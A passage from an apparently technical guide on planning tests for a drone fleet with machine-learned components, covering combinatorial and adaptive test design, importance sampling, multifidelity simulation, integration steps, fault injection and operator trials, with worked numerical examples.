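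Continuous factors such as wind speed pose a similar problem, because testers must first divide them into a finite number of values (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2022). If they test at 2, 6 and 10 m/s and the drone shakes badly only near 8 m/s, no array built from those values will find the fault. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for learned detectors but suggests adding random tests, because a fault may depend on a combination of more than *t* factors. The owner should use both for the drone's detector, and draw the wind speeds for the random tests from the whole range.

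### Adaptive search

The designs above fix every test in advance. In an adaptive search, testers run a few tests, fit a cheap statistical model to the results, and use the model to predict the outcome of tests they haven't run. The model also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. After a few simulated approaches to a cable, its predictions might look like this:

| Candidate test | Predicted clearance | Standard deviation | Clearance minus two standard deviations |
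|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 8 m/s, day | 2.6 m | 0.2 m | 2.2 m |
| Wind 12 m/s, day | 2.0 m | 0.3 m | 1.4 m |
| Wind 8 m/s, dusk | 2.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |

A search that always chose the lowest prediction would run the 12 m/s test. A common alternative is to choose the lowest value in the last column, which selects the dusk test. The predicted clearance at dusk is larger, but so little is known about dusk that the actual clearance could be much smaller than predicted. After the run, the testers add the result, refit the model and choose again.

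This suits tests that take minutes or hours, since fitting the model takes little time in comparison. It also needs a measurement of how close each run came to failing. If the testers record only "pass", all successful runs look the same, and the results can't guide the model towards failures. Real flights can work too, but the owner may not want to search for conditions that crash a real drone.

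Such methods usually search within a situation that someone has already described. A search that varies only wind and light will never find a failure that needs a second drone. The control-loop analysis and accident records can both supply these situations. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) began with 2,295 US crash reports involving automated cars. They grouped similar crashes into 20 clusters and used a language model to write one simulator scenario for each, so that a budget of 20 tests would cover varied situations. They report some interesting failures, though they tested a simple driving rule, not a commercial system.

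Of 1,911 crashes with a readable description, they kept only the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. The clusters also distort frequencies by design. Only one of the 235 crashes (0.4%) happened at a traffic circle, compared with at least one scenario in 20 (5%).

### Estimating a rate from chosen tests

An adaptive search concentrates on conditions where the drone is likely to fail, so 10 failures in 50 runs does not mean the drone would fail 20% of the time in use. To estimate the failure rate in use, testers can draw conditions at random from the operational profile, for example by picking past inspections at random from the fleet's logs and reproducing them. They should draw all the conditions of an inspection together, because if it is usually windier at dusk, drawing the wind and the light separately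 would produce too few windy dusks.

Random sampling is the right default for the flights and fleet trials that support a final claim, but it is inefficient for rare conditions. Importance sampling is a way around this. Testers deliberately draw dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to correct for it:

weight = how often the condition occurs in use / how often the testers drew it

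Suppose strong gusts occur on 1% of flights, and the testers simulate 500 flights with strong gusts and 500 without. The drone fails on 50 of the gusty flights and none of the others. Each gusty flight has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and each other flight has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.1%, whereas the raw count would have given 5%.

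The standard error of this estimate is about 0.013 percentage points. Ordinary random sampling would need about 55,000 flights instead of 1,000 to be as precise, but this comparison assumes that the drone never fails without strong gusts. The 500 successes show only that it fails on fewer than 0.6% of those flights, so the true rate could be several times the estimate. One failure among them would have raised the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Importance sampling works well when testers already know which conditions cause nearly all the failures, but its estimates can be badly wrong when they have overlooked some of those conditions.

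Testers also need to know the probability of drawing each condition, which an adaptive search usually doesn't provide. They can still use the search to learn which conditions are dangerous, then use those results to set fixed drawing probabilities for new tests.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to automated driving. They trained the simulated cars around the test car to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, when these were most likely to lead to a crash. The training left out uneventful moments, which make up almost all driving. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among computer-generated traffic in augmented reality. They estimated that this measured the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

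Choosing only a few moments also keeps the weights manageable, because the weights of successive moves multiply. If the test makes the surrounding cars ten times as likely to make a move at each of six moments, a run with all six moves has a weight of one in a million. With many such moments, a few runs with large weights would dominate the estimate. The method also needs a model of how often people make each move. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model predicts, the estimated crash rate may be far too low.

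Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which hampers both the development and the testing of automated cars. Parashar and Fan describe newer methods that consider the cost of each test when choosing the next one, and some that choose between simulated and real tests as they go. These cost-aware methods are the closest to the owner's problem.

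The owner can use weights even with only four fleet trials. If one inspection day in five is gusty, four randomly chosen days have a 0.8⁴ = 41% chance of including no gusty day. To make sure the fleet flies in both conditions, the owner could instead hold two trials on gusty days and two on calm ones, then weight each gusty-day result by 0.4 and each calm-day result by 1.6.

### Interchangeable drones

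Many fleet configurations differ only in which drone does what. If each of the twelve drones can be inspecting, returning or waiting, there are 3¹² = 531,441 configurations. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number in each mode matters, so "ten inspecting, one returning, one waiting" counts as one case instead of 132. That leaves (14 × 13) / 2 = 91 cases, which a simulator could run in an afternoon if each took a few minutes.

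Running each case once doesn't give a failure rate, because the cases are not equally common. "Four in each mode" covers 34,650 configurations, while "all twelve inspecting" covers one. To estimate one, the testers can weight each case by how often it occurs in the fleet's logs.

The reduction is invalid if it matters which drone is in which mode:

- *Position.* Two returning drones may collide if they start side by side but not if they start at opposite ends of the bridge. The counts are the same in both cases.
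- *Wear.* A drone with an old battery may have to land while it waits. If four drones have old batteries and eight have new ones, testers need to count each group separately, which gives 15 × 45 = 675 cases.
- *Learning.* If each drone adjusts its own detector or controller in flight, the twelve gradually become different machines.

The scheduler can also break the symmetry. If it settles ties in favour of the drone with the lowest number, drone 12 may wait much longer than drone 1. Testers can check for such differences by swapping the drones' roles in a few configurations and running them again. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the drones are not interchangeable.

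### Which tests to run first

Even a well-chosen set of tests may take too long to run. Arrieta (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, cites a case in which 20 realistic simulated tests took about 8.2 hours, or 25 minutes each. At that rate, a hundred tests would take more than 40 hours, and a ten-hour overnight run would have time for only 24. Testers can remove some tests from the set, which is called test selection. They can also use test prioritisation, which means keeping every test but running those most likely to find a fault first, so that they will probably miss fewer faults if they run out of time.

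Arrieta compared 11 ways of ordering tests on six models built in Simulink, a common tool for simulating machines and their controllers. Some put the tests with the most suspicious output signals first. One measure of suspicion adds up the sizes of all the changes in a signal. A brake command that goes 0, 1, 0, 1 scores 3, while one that goes 0, 0.5, 1, 1 scores 1, and the jumpier signal is more likely to indicate a fault. Others put the most dissimilar tests first, or those that exercise the most parts of the model.

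No technique was best in every case, but most usually beat the baseline ordering. Techniques that used the model's internals did slightly better than those that used only inputs and outputs, but took longer to compute. On half of the models, starting with the tests that exercised the most parts overall worked better than starting with those that added the most parts not yet exercised. This is surprising, because the first rule can put several nearly identical tests at the top. The owner should therefore try two or three orderings on old test results before relying on one.

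Tests can also be chosen faster. *What Not to Test (for Cyber-Physical Systems)* (Ling and Menzies, 2021) presents a method that, on six models, chose tests at least as good as an earlier method's in seconds instead of hours, although each simulation still takes as long to run. Ling and Menzies also found that pushing measures such as signal jumpiness beyond a certain point added little to the ability to find faults. They judged each set of tests by whether it could detect small deliberate changes to a model, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus, so a set that does well by this measure may still miss a late radio message.

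When tests differ in length, the owner can rank them by the expected number of faults found per hour. A 10-minute test with a 5% chance of finding a fault finds 0.3 per hour on average, so it should come before an hour-long test with a 20% chance, which finds 0.2. If failing the longer test would mean a collision and failing the shorter one only a delay, the owner may reasonably reverse the order.

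### Signs of poor coverage

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring coverage as the share of pairs, triples and larger combinations that a set of tests includes, and using the untested remainder to help estimate the remaining risk. The drone's four factors have 54 pairs of settings. If 20 hand-picked flights include only 39 of them, coverage is 72%, and the testers can plan the next flights to include the 15 missing pairs. Some of those pairs may be impossible, and the testers should remove them from the total.

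The same count works for combinations that occur in service. The 2022 paper on combinatorial testing for machine learning compares sets of combinations to find those that are in one set but not the other. If the fleet's logs contain flights below the deck with a wet lens and the tests don't, the owner has found a gap in the tests before it causes an accident. A high percentage of combinations covered should reassure the owner less than a gap should worry them. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests can activate more of a neural network's neurons without finding more defects, so it judges tests by the failures they expose.

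After the planned tests pass, the owner can run about 20 more simulated flights drawn at random from the operational profile. If several fail, the planned tests missed a common problem. The testers should then check whether the planned tests included each failed flight's combination of settings. If a combination was never tested, they need to test more combinations. If it was tested and passed, they may need to repeat tests, divide a factor such as wind more finely, or add a new factor.

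## Dividing runs between simulators and physical tests

Those 20 extra flights are reassuring only if the simulator would show the failures a real drone would have. Testers can run the same scenario in a simple simulator, in a detailed one, on a rig with real hardware, or at a real bridge. Each of these reproduces real conditions more fully than the one before and costs more per run. The owner has to decide how many runs of each kind to buy and which scenarios need the expensive ones.

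### The set-ups and their prices

The prices below are invented and use the same units as the earlier examples.

| Set-up | What is real | Price per run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | Planning and scheduling software | 0.1 | Camera images, detector errors, most effects of wind |
| Detailed simulator | All the drone's software, including the detector | 1 | Real light and dirt, vibration, the timing of the real computer |
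| Hardware rig | The drone's computer, perhaps its camera and radio | 3 | Flight itself, such as gusts on the airframe |
| Flight by one drone | The drone and the weather | 10 | The other eleven drones |
| Fleet trial | Everything | 300 | Conditions that don't occur that day |

Many set-ups mix simulated and physical parts. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, describe a car test along ten dimensions, including the road, the other road users, the weather, radio communication, the sensors and the car's motion. Each part can be simulated, real, or emulated with a physical stand-in. For example, a balloon can stand in for a car, a lane wetted by sprinklers for rain, and a robot at the steering wheel for a driver. A general name such as "hardware-in-the-loop" is therefore a poor guide to what a test can show, because two rigs with the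 same name may contain very different models of how the car moves.

### Assigning test cases to test benches

Steimle and colleagues propose a method for choosing a set-up for each test case. It has eight steps, condensed here to five:

1. Exclude every bench that cannot run the part under test.
2. Work out how accurate each model must be for this case, and over what range. Exclude models that fall short.
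3. Combine the remaining parts into complete set-ups, allowing for any delays or errors that the connections add.
4. Give each set-up a cost score and choose the lowest.
5. Run the test and check whether any model left the range in which it is valid. If one did, discard the result, widen the required range and choose again.

In their example, a car with automated highway driving travels at 120 km/h, and a faster car cuts in 20 m ahead of it. The part under test is a real control unit, which rules out the all-software bench. The hardware rig offers a simple model of the car's motion, valid up to a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², and a detailed one, valid up to 8 m/s². The testers expect the car to brake gently in its lane, so both models qualify. They choose the simple model because its cost score is 3, compared with 4 for the detailed model and 8 for a real car. But the car swerves into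 the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 3.5 m/s², which exceeds the simple model's limit, so they discard the result and repeat the test with the detailed model.

With these illustrative numbers, starting with the simple model costs 3 + 4p on average, where p is the probability that it leaves its range. Starting with the detailed model costs 4, so the simple model is the better start if p is below 25%.

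An earlier method by Schuldt counted a model's quality as one item in the cost score, so it could select a cheap test bench with an invalid model. Steimle and colleagues rightly make validity a precondition. But most models, especially sensor models, have no accepted measure of validity, so experts have to judge it. Steimle and colleagues concede that a strictly automatic version of their method would currently have to reject most simulated parts for lack of objective evidence. The final check, which looks for models that left their valid range, can also miss errors. If the simulated camera's output is too clean, for example, the car may never need to swerve, and no model leaves its range.

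### Correcting a few expensive runs with many cheap ones

The assignment method gives each scenario one set-up. If the owner wants an average over many scenarios, such as the drone's mean clearance from a cable, it can pay to run some scenarios in two. The estimator in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) is, for two simulators,

estimate = E + α × (C_all − C_paired)

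E is the average result of the expensive runs. C_paired is the cheap simulator's average over the same scenarios, and C_all is its average over those scenarios and many more. The best α is ρ times the standard deviation of the expensive results divided by that of the cheap ones, where ρ is the correlation between the expensive and cheap results.

Suppose the owner runs 60 scenarios in the detailed simulator and gets an average clearance of 3.0 m. The simple simulator averages 3.6 m for those 60 and 3.4 m for a set of 400 that includes them, so the 60 were evidently a little easier than usual. With α = 0.9, the corrected estimate is 3.0 + 0.9 × (3.4 − 3.6) = 2.82 m.

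The simple simulator gives clearances 0.6 m too large here, but this error cancels out. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that the simpler model's errors don't bias the estimate. Its results only have to rise and fall with those of the detailed model. "Unbiased" here means that the estimate is correct on average for the detailed simulator, which may itself be wrong about the drone.

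With the best split of runs, the variance of the estimate, relative to spending the same money on expensive runs alone, is

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_cheap / c_dear))²

where c_cheap and c_dear are the prices of a run.

| Correlation ρ | Expensive run costs 3 times as much | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 133% | 105% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 125% | 88% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 52% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 51% | 21% | 6% |

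When a physical test costs 10 times as much as a simulator run, the method breaks even at a correlation of about 0.57 between their results. Below that, simulator runs waste money that would be better spent on physical tests.

For ρ = 0.9 and a cost ratio of 10, the best plan has about 6.5 simple runs for each detailed one. A budget of 100 units pays for the 60 detailed and 400 simple runs above, instead of 100 detailed runs. According to *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (2026), at the best split the last unit of money reduces the variance equally at every level. The owner can use this to check the plan. If ten more simple runs would reduce the variance more than one more detailed run, which costs the same, the plan has too few simple runs.

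The owner also has to measure ρ, which takes paired runs. If 20 pairs give a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.37 to 0.87, so the variance could be from 59% to 109%.

Pass-or-fail results from two simulators often correlate less than people expect. Suppose each simulator shows a failure in 2% of scenarios, and half of those scenarios are the same for both. The simulators agree 98% of the time, but the correlation is only 0.49, because nearly all the agreement comes from scenarios where neither shows a failure. Comparing clearances instead of pass-or-fail results may give a higher correlation.

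For rare failures, testers can instead use the cheap simulator to find the dangerous conditions, then apply importance sampling to the expensive runs. The 2018 survey shows that the resulting estimate is also unbiased, as long as the sampling can draw every condition that occurs in use.

The expensive runs can also be real flights. A flight costs 10 times as much as a detailed simulation, so the same column of the table applies. The estimate is then correct on average for the real drone. This works only if testers can reproduce each flight in the simulator, using the wind and light they measured that day.

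### SimFusion: learning where two simulators agree

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use two simulators to find failures instead of estimating a rate. They tested two open-source driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, each with a detailed simulator and a simple one. Autoware's simple simulator, for example, gives the car the true positions of obstacles instead of simulated laser measurements. The method has two phases:

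1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators, and train a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two will give the same verdict.
2. Search for failures with a genetic algorithm. Run a new scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier gives at least about an 80% chance of agreement, and in the detailed one otherwise.

Each search ran six times, and only failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator counted. The "surrogate" in the table is a rival method that uses a statistical model to predict the results of some detailed runs, so testers can skip them.

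| Average confirmed failures per search | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Autoware, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in, Autoware, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change, FrenetiX, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs (3,085 instead of 4,500). The 2.1 is a ratio of averages, and the separate ratios are 3.2, 1.4 and 2.7. The failures were also more varied. When the researchers grouped similar failures, SimFusion had found 88–100% of the groups, compared with 60–83% for the detailed simulator alone.

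The saving of 31% seems to leave out the training runs. The researchers ran 592 training scenarios in both simulators, and counting the 592 detailed runs reduces the saving to 18%. For Autoware, collecting the training data took 7.4 hours, which raised the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds when spread over six searches. A developer who ran only one pedestrian search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone, so the method saves time only from the second search onward.

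It is also unclear why SimFusion works so well. The simple simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed one, and SimFusion ran 14% more scenarios than the detailed simulator alone in the pedestrian search and 5% fewer in the cut-in search. But the share of scenarios that failed rose, from about 20% to 60% in the pedestrian search. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, because SimFusion found more failures than random switching between simulators did, 17% more with Autoware and 22% more with FrenetiX. But if the 22% applies to the average in the table, random switching would have found about 36 failures with FrenetiX, against 16 for the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain with FrenetiX would then come from mixing the simulators rather than from the classifier, perhaps because each simulator steers the search differently.

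The two simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the training scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but both showed a failure in only 1.7%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply correlations between the verdicts of about 0.05 for one system and −0.14 for the other. According to the paper's text, missed failures were more common than false alarms, but those figures imply the opposite. The researchers chose the scenarios to include many failures, so the correlation may differ in ordinary driving. The estimator from the previous section would still have wasted money on these scenarios.

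A pass in the simple simulator was weak evidence of safety, even where the classifier rated it reliable. When the researchers reran a sample of these passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding faults, but its passes should not count towards a safety claim. The failures it found were also confirmed only in simulation, not on a real car.

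### Choosing the next run by its price

Other methods choose the scenario and the simulator together. The algorithm in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) estimates how much information each possible run would give per unit of money and picks the run with the highest value. Suppose a simple run costs 0.1 units and should give 0.03 bits of information, while a detailed run costs 1 unit and should give 0.2 bits. The simple run gives 0.3 bits per unit and the detailed run 0.2, so the algorithm chooses the simple one. After several simple runs, another may give only 0.01 bits, or 0.1 bits per unit, and the algorithm would then choose the detailed run.

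Sorokin and colleagues describe MFBO-Drive, a 2026 method that makes the same kind of joint choice for automated driving. Such methods depend on a statistical model of how the levels relate. If that model overestimates how well the simple simulator predicts the drone's behavior, the algorithm will keep choosing cheap runs that provide little information about the drone.

Researchers at Purdue and Virginia Tech apply the idea to requirements. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested an object detector on simulated video of a drive through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and with a quarter of the view blocked. For each requirement, they keep a probability P that the detector meets it, and measure the remaining uncertainty as

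H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

H is 1 when P is 50% and falls towards 0 as P approaches 0 or 100%. The algorithm picks tests that reduce H while using little of the budget, and it stops when H is below 0.01, where P is either below about 0.1% or above about 99.9%.

Seif and colleagues report 41% lower cost but don't say in their slides what they compared it with. One of their requirements, that the detector's average confidence be above 80%, is a poor measure of safety because a detector can be confident and wrong. The approach suits an owner with a list of requirements, because it stops testing those already settled.

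### Simulated and real driving compared

The 2021 study *Mind the Gap!* by Stocco and colleagues ran the same tests on a 1:16 scale car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and track. They disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. Three kinds of steering network each drove one lap at each strength of each effect. Including the crafted attacks described below, the tests took 642 laps.

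Of the 285 pairs of laps with ordinary disturbances, 58% had equally severe outcomes in both settings, 27% had worse outcomes in reality and 15% had worse outcomes in simulation. Of the 36 pairs with attacks, which are disturbances designed to fool the network, none had a worse outcome in reality and 44% had a worse outcome in simulation. No single correction factor could fix a simulator that produces outcomes that are too mild for blur and too severe for attacks.

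Tests that pass in simulation matter most to a tester who hopes to skip physical tests. Of 86 such tests, 25 (29%) failed on the real track. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict which ones would fail from the network's uncertainty during the simulated lap. Running only the more uncertain half on the real car would have avoided 51% of the physical tests and caught 21 of the 25 failures. The 4 missed failures were all severe, meaning the car left the track for good. The paper reports 5% missed, which is 4 of all 86 tests, but 4 is 19% of the 21 severe failures.

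This evidence is old and comes from a toy car driven at walking pace with no traffic. The researchers trained separate networks for the real and simulated tracks, so some of the gap may come from training rather than the simulator. The percentages may not apply to a full-size drone, but the owner has no reason to assume a smaller gap without measuring it.

### What an idealised fleet simulation hides

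Simulating the whole fleet adds assumptions about how the drones affect one another. An error in one of these assumptions can hide the interaction that the owner wants to test.

*Radio delay.* If a simulator delays every message by the average of 0.5 s, no order to leave a block can miss its 2-second limit. If one real order in 1,000 takes more than 2 seconds, and delays are independent, a day with 400 hand-overs has a 33% chance of at least one late order. Real delays also come in bursts, so testers should record them at a bridge and replay them in their original order to preserve the bursts.

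Simulated drones usually share one perfect clock. A real drone whose clock is 3 s fast may enter its block 3 s early, which exceeds the 2 s margin. A simulator that updates the drones in numerical order can also settle every tie in favour of drone 1, so the tests never show two drones blocking each other.

*Other machines' behaviour.* If the other eleven drones follow fixed paths, they cannot react to a drone that brakes, so the disturbance cannot spread. Recorded traffic cannot react either. Models that do react can still underestimate the disturbance. In the test of eight cars with cruise control, the last car slowed much more than the simulation predicted.

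*People.* A simulated operator who answers every request at once will never have a queue.

Two simulators may share a mistake. If both assume that messages arrive instantly, their results will agree closely, and neither the correlation nor SimFusion's classifier will reveal the problem. More detailed camera images won't reveal it either, so a simple simulator with realistic delays is better for finding failures caused by message delays than a detailed one without them.

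### Checks for misplaced trust

Steimle and colleagues summarise work by Böde and colleagues, who check the car in simulated runs and use driving tests to check the simulator. The owner should likewise reserve some flights for checking the simulator, and can add cheaper checks.

- *Fly some simulated passes.* Testers often repeat only the simulated failures, which reveals false alarms but no missed failures. If a random sample of 20 simulated passes also succeeds in flight, the owner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such passes hide a real failure.
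- *Write down predictions first.* Testers should record the simulated clearance, detection time and braking before each flight. If they adjust the simulator afterwards to match, they need new flights to test it.
- *Compare several quantities.* In *Mind the Gap!*, the steering angles in simulation and reality were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths differed.
- *Replay known failures.* If the simulated drone survives every situation in which a real one failed, something important is missing.
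- *Change something that must matter.* When testers triple the radio delay, the number of near misses should change. If it doesn't, the delay may not be reaching the scheduler at all.
- *Change something that shouldn't matter.* If halving the simulator's time step turns passes into failures, the verdicts depend on the program's arithmetic.

The owner should repeat the comparison after retraining the detector, because the new version may respond differently to simulated images. If a real flight fails in a scenario that passed in simulation, the testers should look for the condition responsible, such as low sun, and treat all scenarios that passed only in simulation under that condition as untested. Those scenarios need a rig or a real flight until someone has corrected the simulator and checked it against new flights.

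## Running trials of the whole ensemble and re-testing after changes

The owner's plan includes four fleet trials, which cost 1,200 of the 3,000 units. Each trial gives only one result about whole inspections. The owner can also use a trial to test rare events, check the simulator and find where the parts disagree, but only if they plan for this and don't lose the day to a fault that a cheaper set-up would have found.

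### Joining the parts in steps

The Department of Defense recommends assembling the fleet in steps. This takes more sessions than switching everything on together, but it leaves fewer possible causes to check when something fails.

Suppose a team assembles five parts at once, each of which has passed its own tests, and the assembly fails every time. Leaving aside combinations of three or more parts, there are 15 possible causes: any of the five parts, since their own tests may have missed something, or any of the ten pairs. If the team instead adds the parts one at a time and the failure first appears with the fourth, the cause must be the fourth part alone or its combination with one of the three already there, which leaves four possible causes.

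Joining five parts in steps takes four sessions instead of one. Suppose tracing a fault takes two more sessions after joining in steps, and eight more after joining everything at once. If p is the chance of a fault, the expected totals are 4 + 2p and 1 + 8p sessions, which are equal at p = 50%. The chance is probably above 50% for a fleet with a retrained detector and a scheduler that has never controlled a real drone. If the fleet differs from last year's by only one camera bracket, the chance is probably lower, and the owner can reasonably join everything at once.

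According to the guidebook, learned models usually move from pure simulation to real hardware connected to a simulator, then to prototypes and finally to near-production machines. Each stage takes more manual work and preparation time than the last. The example fleet could be tested in the following order.

| Step | What joins | What the step can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduler and twelve simulated drones | Two drones in one block |
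| 2 | Recorded radio delays | Late orders that break the block rule |
| 3 | One drone's real computer and radio | Slow replies under full load |
| 4 | One flying drone, eleven simulated | Gusts that push it out of its block |
| 5 | Four flying drones, eight simulated | Rotor wash and radio interference between neighbours |
| 6 | Twelve flying drones and their operators | Failures that need the full number |

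Before engineers integrate a learned component, it should have completed its own tests on realistic inputs, and the rest of the system should be stable. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the component or the rest of the system caused a change in behavior. Engineers who already know how the component behaves can also adjust it without guessing.

Retraining complicates the order of the steps. If step 5 exposes a fault in the detector, the developers have to retrain it and repeat every step that included it, while others on the project want to move on. This is a reason to add the detector late, but finding its problems late is also expensive. The owner might therefore run it early on recorded images, without letting it control anything, and connect it to the brakes at step 3.

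### Planning the days at the bridge

Much of the cost of a fleet trial is transport, permits and crew, so a second day at the same bridge might cost 100 units instead of 300. The owner can use one day for an ordinary inspection, which counts as evidence for the claim about service, and the other for injected faults, which don't count. The inspection should come first, because someone may change a setting in response to the faults.

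Testers can learn far more about rare events by injecting faults than by waiting for them to occur. If they cut the link ten times on each of four extra days and nothing fails, the upper limit on the share of outages that cause a failure is 7.2%, compared with 95% after a single natural outage. This holds only if the 40 outages differ. Cutting the link ten times while every drone is parked is closer to one test than ten, so some cuts should come during a hand-over and others while drones are already waiting for the operator.

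The contracts and the hazard table show which faults to inject. Four candidates are late orders, a drone that drops out, a wrong position report and a busy operator. With a covering array, testers can try every pair of these faults in five hours.

| Hour | Late orders | Drone drops out | Wrong position | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
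| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The plan is efficient, but if the fleet lands at the first sign of trouble, the later faults in that hour never affect it, and some pairs counted as covered have not been tested. The testers should check the logs to confirm that each fault took effect, and repeat the hour with fewer faults if any did not.

During these hours, each drone can fly in its own altitude band. If two drones enter the same block, testers can then record a failure without the drones colliding. The height separation also removes most of the rotor wash between drones, so testers have to study that separately in step 5.

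If the drones have a runtime safety layer that switches from the learned controller to a simpler one, the testers should trigger it too. The Department of Defense treats this arrangement as a small system of systems with its own failure modes. It wants evidence that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the system switches in time in both directions, and that the simpler controller can do the job. The testers should also trigger all twelve fallbacks in the fleet at once, to check for a surge of requests like the one in San Francisco.

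Published multi-vehicle trials help with designing new ones, even when their results are old. The eight-car cruise-control test of 2019 is out of date as evidence about current cars, but its design was economical. One small, planned disturbance at the front revealed the problem, and the disturbance's growth from car to car showed how it spread. The fleet's testers could similarly slow one drone by a fixed amount and measure how late each of the others becomes. Methods that search simulations of several automated cars, such as EVITA (2026), can suggest which disturbance to try.

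### What to record

The logs from the machines need to record the contract quantities and the load on shared parts, and they need a common clock. If two drones' clocks differ by 1 s and the drones fly at 5 m/s, the logs misplace one relative to the other by 5 m. Testers then can't tell whether the drones came close or properly check the 2-second limit on orders.

Each log should also record the version of every program on each drone and the data used to train the drone's detector. Without this, nobody can tell later which configuration of the fleet was tested.

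The recording equipment will probably have to be part of the machine, so testers should agree on it with the designers early in development. A logger added the week before the trial can cause new problems. In the stopping-distance example, a logger on the shared computer could delay the brake command, as the video recorder did.

### Real drones among simulated ones

In steps 4 and 5, the scheduler controls real and simulated drones together. A session with four real drones costs about 100 units if the cost per drone is the same as in a fleet trial (300 / 12 = 25). The scheduler still manages twelve drones, eight of them simulated, so the session can expose long queues and late hand-overs.

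A mixed session with four real drones tests few physical interactions, because those drones form only 6 of the fleet's 66 pairs. With six real drones per session, the testers could fly every pair together at least once by dividing the twelve drones into four groups of three and flying every combination of two groups. This takes six sessions and costs 900 units, three times as much as one trial with all twelve. Mixed sessions therefore save money when testing for problems with messages and scheduling, but not when checking every physical pair. If the drones are identical, the owner may not need to check every pair.

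The simulated members need checking too. The Department of Defense warns that a simulation testers have approved for conventional machines will probably need new approval for AI-enabled ones. For example, a simulated drone that is accurate enough to test radio coverage may look nothing like a drone to another drone's detector.

### Using scarce operators well

Trained operators may be harder to book than drones, but the guidebook calls for assessing training with representative users, not with engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. Developers are a poor substitute because the one who wrote the request screen will read it faster than anyone else.

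More operators are usually worth more than more requests per operator. Suppose average response times differ between operators with a standard deviation of 4 s, and one operator's responses vary around that operator's average by 6 s. For 60 requests in total, the standard error of the average is:

- with one operator: √(4²/1 + 6²/60) = 4.1 s
- with six operators, ten requests each: √(4²/6 + 6²/60) = 1.8 s

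The owner can collect most of these responses with a simulated fleet, and bring the six operators to the bridge in pairs. Half of the operators should practise the difficult hours first and the other half the easy ones. Otherwise, the testers may mistake learning for an effect of the faults.

The guidebook recommends measuring workload in normal operation and beyond, within safety limits, and checking that people still understand the information during realistic spikes. It also notes that people often lose engagement when AI takes over their tasks. A test that begins with a burst of requests will therefore miss an important case, in which the operator has disengaged before the burst. To cover this case, the testers should let an operator watch an uneventful flight for two hours before all twelve drones send requests for help.

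The testers can pause the display and ask operators where drone 7 will go next, since asking whether they understood the situation isn't enough. If an operator is wrong, the drone may have been behaving correctly but unpredictably, which matters when the operator has to intervene. The last hour of the day can be free play, where nobody follows a script.

### Tracing a failure by groups

Suppose the twelve-drone fleet fails in the same way each time, and the logs show no broken contract. If one drone causes it, whatever the company, the testers can find that drone by halving:

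1. Fly six drones. If the failure occurs, the cause is among them. Otherwise it is among the other six.
2. Fly three of the six suspects.
3. Fly one of the three that remain. If it fails, the search is over.
4. If it passes, fly one of the last two.

Four trials are always enough. Together they need at most 6 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 drones, which at 25 units per drone costs less than one fleet trial.

Halving is unreliable when the failure occurs only if two particular drones fly together. If they are drones 3 and 9, the testers fly drones 1 to 6, then 7 to 12, and both halves pass. Of the 66 possible pairs, 36 have one member in each half, so this happens about 55% of the time. The testers may then conclude that the original failure was a fluke.

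The testers can avoid this by dividing the fleet into three groups of four drones and flying each pair of groups together, which takes three trials. Any two drones belong to at most two groups, so at least one trial includes both.

| A with B | A with C | B with C | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | One drone in A combined with one in B |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | One drone in A, or two drones in A together |
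| Fails | Fails | Fails | Several causes, or something common to all drones |
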